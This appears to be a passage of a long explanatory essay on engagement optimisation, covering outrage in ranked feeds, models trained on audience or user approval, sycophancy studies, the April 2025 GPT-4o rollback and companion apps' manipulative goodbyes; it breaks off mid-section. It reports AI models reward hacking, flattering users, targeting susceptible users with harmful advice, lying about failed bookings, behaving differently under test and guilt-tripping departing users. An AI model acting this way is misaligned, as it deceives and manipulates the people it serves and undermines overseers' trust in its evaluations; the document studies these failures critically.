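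## Outrage in feeds and posts optimized for engagement

A social media feed is a very large closed loop driven by clicks, replies and other recorded behaviour. It has far more data than the image loops did, but the data do not measure what people felt.

Researchers have studied outrage, which is anger at a perceived moral wrong, especially closely. A feed might lead people to express more outrage in their posts, feel more of it as they read, or think worse of the people the outrage is aimed at. Most studies measure only one or two of these separate effects.

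### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it could show, the platform predicts how likely the user is to take various actions. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten of them, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In simplified form, the post's score is

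score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose a feed's ranking formula gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A political insult has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. The insult ranks above the photo, although far fewer people like it. The formula counts a furious reply the same as a friendly one, so outrage can rise in a feed without anyone at the company asking for it.

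### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook's "angry" button is the best-known example. In 2016 the company let users respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from internal documents that from 2017 Facebook's ranking treated each of these reactions as worth five likes. Although the headline mentions only anger, Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stresses that the extra weight applied to all five reactions. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook gave reactions more weight because choosing one took an extra step, which suggested that the post had made a stronger impression.

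Some staff warned at the time that the change could favour controversial posts and spam. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Mark Zuckerberg encouraged people to press "angry" on posts they disliked, and they did not know that this would bring them more such posts.

According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company eventually reduced the weight to zero, which had no effect on engagement according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, so the extra weight may have gained the company very little.

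The documents are good evidence that changing a ranking weight can change which posts spread. They are weaker evidence about what people feel, because people press "angry" on reports of cruelty as well as on posts meant to provoke them, and some press it without being angry.

### Twitter's ranking compared with a chronological feed

People choose whom to follow, so their feeds may be angry because the people they follow are angry. Milli and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) tried to separate the algorithm's effect from this choice. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the team also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the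 author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. Participants answered questions about hostility and the opposing side only for political tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
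| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | – | 0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side after the tweet | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking increased both the anger expressed in tweets and the anger readers felt. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel less angry, reasoning that a platform would want people to leave in a good mood and come back. Readers also felt slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the algorithm seems to favour emotional tweets in general and angry ones most.

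Participants rated both the anger in each tweet and their own, and feeling angry may have led them to see more anger in the tweets. But the results for expressed anger were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets instead. A bigger limitation is that participants had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts a participant did not follow, so the comparison covers all of Twitter's recommendations, not just the order of posts.

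The team also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from having fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

### How likes teach people to express outrage

Ranking can also change what people write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, then tested whether likes and shares for outraged tweets on one day predicted more outrage the next. Their model adjusted for how much each person tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much feedback their other tweets received.

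When the feedback for outrage doubled, outrage the next day rose by 2 to 3%, so someone who would otherwise have written 40 outraged tweets would write about one more. The effect is small, although it could build up over months, and it was larger among people with a shorter history on the site. It is also only a correlation. A growing scandal could bring more likes one day and more outrage the next, although the result held up when the team controlled for events on particular days.

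Two experiments with 240 people provided firmer evidence of cause and effect. In one, participants scrolled through a simulated feed and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect likes. Outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them increasingly often. Those whose feed had been 75% outrage favoured outraged tweets by about five to one on their first choice, before receiving any likes. In the other experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. Likes can therefore encourage either kind of post, and on real platforms they encourage outrage because outraged posts tend to attract more of them.

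None of this shows that people became angrier. Participants had a reason to pick whatever earned likes, and Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues note that they measured expression, not the emotion itself. Readers of a post may easily confuse the two. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues later asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote a tweet, then asked other people to judge the same tweets. The observers consistently inferred more outrage than the writers reported, which could make people think their opponents are more hostile than they are.

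### Changing feeds and measuring attitudes

In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's involvement (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

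The team ran two experiments, each with its own control group. One pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting the number people saw by 91%. The other added hostile posts, increasing exposure by 23%. Each change lasted a week. The table shows the effects compared with the control groups, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, reported while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
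| Sadness, reported while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, reported while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, reported after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |

The anger did not last, as the team found no significant effect when they asked about emotions after the experiment. The short survey in the feed often appeared just after the spot for a hostile post, so the five-point effect probably reflects a reaction to something the person had just read.

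The change in warmth was still detectable after the experiment, but it was small and uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees in the first experiment. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift to about three years of rising hostility between American parties, which sounds impressive mainly because the yearly change is only about 0.7 degrees. They did not test how long the shift would last. Still, the experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect attitudes, because the team assigned feeds at random, people read them in their normal setting, and three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

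The 2024 paper found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts. *Science* published a revised version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. The revised version also reports a shift of about two points in feelings towards the other party.

Other feed experiments barely changed attitudes. During the 2020 US election, a team led by Andrew Guess gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues note that the change had no significant effect on hostility between parties, even after three months. Another large experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook and also found no effect on polarization.

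These results do not necessarily conflict with those on X. A chronological feed changes nearly everything a person sees, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. The experiments also ran on different platforms in different years. All of them changed the feeds of a small share of users while everyone else kept writing for the old algorithm. If people learn from ranking to write angrier posts, switching a few readers to a different feed would not undo that.

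### Do people want the outrage?

A platform could argue, with some support, that its ranking only satisfies existing demand. Researchers once suspected YouTube of leading viewers step by step to extreme videos, but later studies found that many viewers reached them through subscriptions and links from other sites. Communication researcher Richard Huskey, quoted by UC Davis, was surprised to find that people seemed to prefer negative content more when they felt worse.

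Clicks are poor evidence of what people want. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes a study in which more than 500,000 Americans saw political posts on Facebook. They engaged more with posts that contradicted their views than with posts that agreed with them, often out of outrage. Someone who writes an angry reply may still wish they had never seen the post.

Twitter's own tests found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site, yet participants in Milli and colleagues' study were less keen on the political tweets it chose than on those in the chronological feed. Survey answers have their own bias, since people may not want to admit that they enjoy a fight. But the same participants were willing to keep tweets attacking their opponents. I think the most likely explanation is that people want some outrage, provided it is aimed at the other side, and that engagement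 ranking gives them more than they want, including a lot aimed at them.

### Moloch's Bargain: models trained to win an audience

Developers can train a language model to write new posts based on whatever an audience prefers, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to competition in which each participant's gain leaves everyone worse off.

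The audiences were simulated. GPT-4o mini, a model from OpenAI, played 20 people with different biographies. Training went as follows.

1. The model received a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post.
2. Each simulated person commented on both versions and chose one.
3. The training program adjusted the model to make the version chosen by the majority more probable, and discarded the other.

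El and Zou call this rejection fine-tuning. For a source text a and a winning message m, it minimizes

L = −log π(m | a),

where π(m | a) is the probability that the model assigns to the winning message. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learns to predict the comments. If tᵢ is the comment of person i, the loss becomes

L = −log π(m | a) − λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, both messages),

where λ sets the importance of the comments. A vote shows only which version won, whereas a comment may explain which part of it appealed to the reader.

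The table shows the results for text feedback, which on average raised win rates slightly more than rejection fine-tuning did. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o detected the problem.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
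|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| | | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| | | Disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 |
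| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0 | 1.4 |

In their summary, El and Zou highlight a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside a 188.6% increase in disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about three more in every hundred. Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training. For elections, the summary combines results from different models, listing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes alongside Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism.

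Of the problems El and Zou measured, populist rhetoric is the closest to outrage. In one example, text from an untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while text from the trained versions warned of an assault on it by the "radical progressive left". El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. The other problems were less consistent. With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

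El and Zou measured each increase in harmful content against the untrained model, so some of it might come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages the audience chose. A control model trained on randomly picked messages would have shown how much the audience's preferences contributed. The disinformation label also covers minor errors, such as a flagged post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the source had said at least 78.

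Only the sales task was tested with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This supports the method, but people choosing a phone case may be easier to simulate than people reacting to an insult. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network of AI agents and found that 80% of the accounts that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement on their other posts. If simulated readers are less drawn to hostility than real ones, El and Zou's experiment could understate how far a model would move towards outrage. The simulated audience also had no feelings, so the experiment shows what the models wrote but not how it would make people feel.

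### Training on real clicks

Meta has trained a text generator on the behaviour of real Facebook users. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started with past ads that were identical except for their text. They trained a reward model to predict which version people clicked more, then trained the generator, AdLlama, to maximize

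reward − β · (distance from the original model) − α · (length of the text).

The length penalty is there because the generator otherwise tended to write ads that were too long, much as AffectGPT-R1 padded its answers with emotion words.

In a ten-week trial in 2024, nearly 35,000 advertisers randomly received either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%. If the imitation model's ads drew 300 clicks per 10,000 views, AdLlama's would draw about 320. The reported p-value of 0.03 implies a plausible range of roughly 1 to 13% for the increase. The trial shows that training a generator on clicks can produce more clicks from real people. It did not test whether the ads relied on anger or any other emotion.

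Experiments on AI-written posts have also tested gentler emotions than outrage. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that people engaged more with donation appeals written by a language model than with those written by people (Cohen's d of 0.20). Tailoring an appeal to the reader helped the human writers slightly but made no difference for the model. A gain of this size for kind messages is weak evidence about angry ones, because human writers have had plenty of practice at provoking anger.

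### AI-made rage bait

Rage bait is content designed to make people angry so they pay attention to it. Oxford University Press chose the term as its word of the year for 2025, after its use tripled in twelve months. The sociologist Angèle Christin told Stanford University (2025) that rage bait usually comes from social media users who want visibility and income, and that angry replies help it spread.

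Rage bait was common before AI-generated posts were. Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Characterization*, ran a classifier over 17.4 million Japanese posts on X from October 2022 to June 2023 and labelled 6.4% of them as rage bait. These posts spread faster than others, and their replies expressed more anger, disgust and fear.

The 6.4% may be too high. The classifier learned from labels by GPT-5.4 mini, which had found rage bait in only 4.1% of a random sample of 20,000 posts. If that was also the true rate in the larger collection, nearly half of the posts the classifier flagged were false alarms. The two sets were filtered differently, so this is only a rough check. Rage bait is also hard to define in practice because it depends on the author's intention. Two human annotators agreed on only 78.5% of posts.

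Evidence on AI-made rage bait comes mostly from journalism and case studies. The Independent describes AI-generated videos made to provoke outrage, some on pages whose owners are unknown. It also cites a Times investigation into a creator in Sri Lanka who reportedly made hundreds of thousands from false, inflammatory posts, including claims about council housing. *AI generation of rage bait* (2025), a study in *New Media & Society*, uses case studies to argue that such content contributes to online abuse.

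These reports establish that people use generators for this purpose and that it can pay, but not that AI-made posts anger people more than human-made ones do. The main advantage may be cost. Someone who can make a hundred videos in a day can publish them all, see which ones spread and make more like those. This would be the selection loop again, with the platform's audience providing the scores for free. The creator also gets paid for views, so they earn the same whether a viewer was furious, amused or trying to work out if the video was real.

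## Chatbots trained on user approval

Meta's ad generator learned from clicks, and everyone who saw an ad read the same text. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, who can rate it immediately with a thumbs-up or a heart. These ratings cost the developer almost nothing and are a clearer sign of approval than clicks. But people may approve of a reply because it is correct, because it is kind, or because it agrees with them, and the rating does not show which.

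### Turning hearts into a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, on the hearts that users gave its replies. Meta chose hearts partly because they were linked to continued use. When a new user's rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%.

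1. The team collected a million replies, each with the conversation leading up to it, and labelled them 1 if the user had given a heart and 0 if not. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they added extra examples until hearts made up 10% of the data.
2. A reward model learned to predict the probability of a heart.
3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more probable. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety did the same on other prompts.

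The reward model was very good at comparing chatbots. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of Meta AI had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which real users gave them hearts. This is far higher than the correlations for emotion in pictures, but it is based on averages over many conversations, and the model was predicting hearts rather than feelings.

Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

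| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, or 28 more per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert judgments. Because its scale has no natural zero, percentage changes in the score show the direction of the change better than its size.

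The chatbots trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even when the user showed no sign of leaving. This is reward hacking, and a company optimizing for time spent would want the opposite.

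Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. People in the trial were not asked how they felt or whether the replies had helped them.

### When approval favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, with the usual penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, training changes the probability of reply y to prompt x to

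π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z,

where r is the reward, β is the strength of the optimization and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that every reply agreeing with the false belief earns Δ more than every reply correcting it. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(βΔ).

If βΔ is 1, optimization raises a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 54%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. The same bias in the reward therefore increases agreement most where the model was already unsure. Real rewards also vary among agreeing replies, and under strong optimization a few replies with very high rewards can dominate the result.

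The bias toward agreement can come from the people who compare replies. If the reward model fits their choices exactly, the average gap in reward between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. The reward may not favour agreement even when raters prefer it most of the time. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten corrections, and prefer it 60% of the time over each of nine corrections but only 1% of the time over the tenth. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so the reward favours correction on average.

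Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with the user. They used questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so preference training can push a model toward or away from agreement.

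Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that thumbs-up ratings may be more biased than the judgments of paid raters, because the person rating the reply is the one who holds the false belief. They also propose penalizing replies that agree with a false belief. In the simple case above, the penalty would equal Δ. This requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, even when it is only implied, and a model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

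### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

A developer can also reward the user's apparent emotion directly. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, with a system that helps people find and book places. A simulated user answered each of the system's replies with text and an emotion label, such as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. The system received 1 point for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. As with AffectGPT-R1, the algorithm scored each reply relative to other replies to the same user message.

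The table shows the results for the main model, Llama-3.2-3B, in 3,000 simulated conversations per version. The last column shows how often replies left out or made up details.

| Training reward | Tasks completed | Average emotion (−1 to 1) | Detail errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
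| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

With one model, rewarding emotion alone made the simulated users happier, but the system completed fewer of their tasks. With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the same reward raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%. Adding a reward for task success gave the highest completion rate with both models.

Feng and colleagues also tested the version with both rewards on people, who rated their mood after the conversation at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without the emotion features or the reward training. With only about a hundred ratings of each version, this difference is weak evidence. The share of conversations with a warm closing rose from 10 to 22%, a milder form of the goodbyes at Meta. They did not test the version trained on emotion alone on people, so it is unclear whether users would stay happy with a system that got their bookings wrong.

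### Models that singled out susceptible users

Before Meta published its results, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what might happen if some users rewarded harmful replies (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model with prior safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Others wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed.

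The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users to give in to temptation when they rewarded it for doing so, and it claimed that failed bookings had gone through. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

In the first of these experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The team then changed the conversations about temptation so that only 2% of users did, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Background descriptions implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat the others appropriately, which was the way to earn the most reward from both groups. It still did so when the descriptions contained other cues instead of gullibility.

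Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies.

- **Adding safety data.** Ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering conversations.** GPT-4o mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

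Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. They showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit susceptible users. It does not show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because the team decided what the simulated users would reward. Later evidence from real users shows milder effects. In Meta's trial, the model became more cheerful, added needless goodbyes, and scored lower on safety, but its training also included rewards for helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues did not report whether more susceptible users received different replies, so the trial does not establish whether the model targeted them.

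### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The chatbot began to praise almost any idea, however impractical or harmful, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

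OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms what changed in the update but offers guesses about what caused the sycophancy. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it changed how the model used fresher data and memory (information from a user's earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account was more cautious and called its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the shift larger. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it generally did.

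OpenAI could have tested this by training the same update without the ratings, but neither account includes such a comparison. Meta's trial is better evidence that rewarding approval changes a chatbot's behaviour, because the three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested users liked the new version. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had rewarded, so a more flattering model was likely to do well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

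Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes.

### Does warmth itself cause errors?

Meta's chatbots became warmer in tone as they were trained to earn hearts from users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer tone could make a model less accurate even without training on user ratings. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

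The team tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the study's abstract are well above this average.

The team also added statements about the user's feelings or beliefs to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

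| What the user added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, so the models were not simply reacting to any emotion. The result for sadness is worrying because people may turn to a warm chatbot when they are sad. But the models' errors are not evidence that anyone believed the wrong answers or felt better because of them.

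Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 7.0 points.

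The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so further training on this material does not generally make a model less accurate. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, also increased errors in some cases, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

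These checks make it likely that some part of the warm style caused the errors, but they do not show which. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, so they partly trained the models to endorse what users said. This cannot explain all the errors, because they also rose when users had expressed no belief. GPT-4o might also have made some replies less accurate while rewriting them, and the team compared only 50 with the originals. A useful next test would be to train models on warm replies that sometimes disagree with the user.

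### Sycophancy in 2026

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford found that sycophancy was still common in the models they tested for a study published in *Science* in March 2026. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the team gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. People answering the same requests said the user was in the right 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. Some reports give the difference as 49%, but Lee argues that it must be in percentage points because the most agreeable model, a version of Llama, scored 94%, 55 points above the human average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had blamed the writer.

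The Stanford team also ran experiments with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize or make up. In an exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants still trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

Newer measurements suggest some progress, at least at Anthropic. The company found that its chatbot, Claude, was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These figures are not comparable with the Stanford results, because an automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, spoke frankly and kept its praise in proportion.

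Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A model that disagrees more will not necessarily give better advice, so developers need to measure both faults. Sonnet 5 seems able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen this affect the model's behaviour only modestly, but test scores could still understate how sycophantic it is with real users.

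It is unclear how much developers still train on user ratings. In 2025 OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but it did not say it would stop using ratings. Han and colleagues suggested that Meta could explore other signals, such as trust or whether users come back. These might discourage tricks like constant goodbyes but could still reward flattery, since the Stanford participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and wanted to return to it.

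## Companion apps that appeal to guilt and loneliness

Meta's researchers suggested that a chatbot could learn from whether users come back. At least one companion app was already doing something similar in 2023. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. Most earn money from subscriptions, adverts or paid extras, so they lose income when users stop using them.

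### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the method used at Chai, an app with millions of daily users. The team took an open language model, trained it further on novels, and had it write four candidate replies to each message. A much smaller reward model then picked the one to send, without changing the chatbot's parameters.

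The team trained the reward model on millions of past replies, labeled automatically by what the user did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, and as a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The team tried each signal separately and both together, giving each version to a different group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the gains over the same chatbot without a reward model.

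| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would normally be active on day 30, the best version would raise that to 13. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations but brought back more users than rewarding long conversations did, so the replies that best prolong a chat are not necessarily the ones that make people return.

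Star ratings were less useful. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance. The paper's summary mentions conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the detailed results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves, but they did not ask users how they felt.

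### What the apps say at goodbye

A user who says goodbye gives the app one last chance to prolong the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye. Among some of the longest conversations, more than half did, so the most engaged users give an app the most chances to keep them talking.

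The team then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the chatbots' replies as manipulative or not, and agreed on nearly all of them.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
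| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, the figure most often quoted from the study. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%) or described physically holding the user back (13%). In 3%, the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies combined two tactics.

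The audit does not show where these replies came from. A company might have trained its model for engagement, or someone might have written clinginess into a character's instructions. The model might also have learned it from romantic fiction and role-play in its training text. Chai, which had published a method for rewarding engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, though its system may have changed since 2023. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some creators may have made their characters possessive on purpose. Flourish's result does show that a companion app can avoid these replies.

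The origin of an emotional appeal is clearer when it is part of the app's interface, because fixed text is a design choice rather than something a chatbot has learned. In a notice quoted by Neuroscience News, Character.ai warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared".

### How long people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

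In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a made-up companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two experiments.

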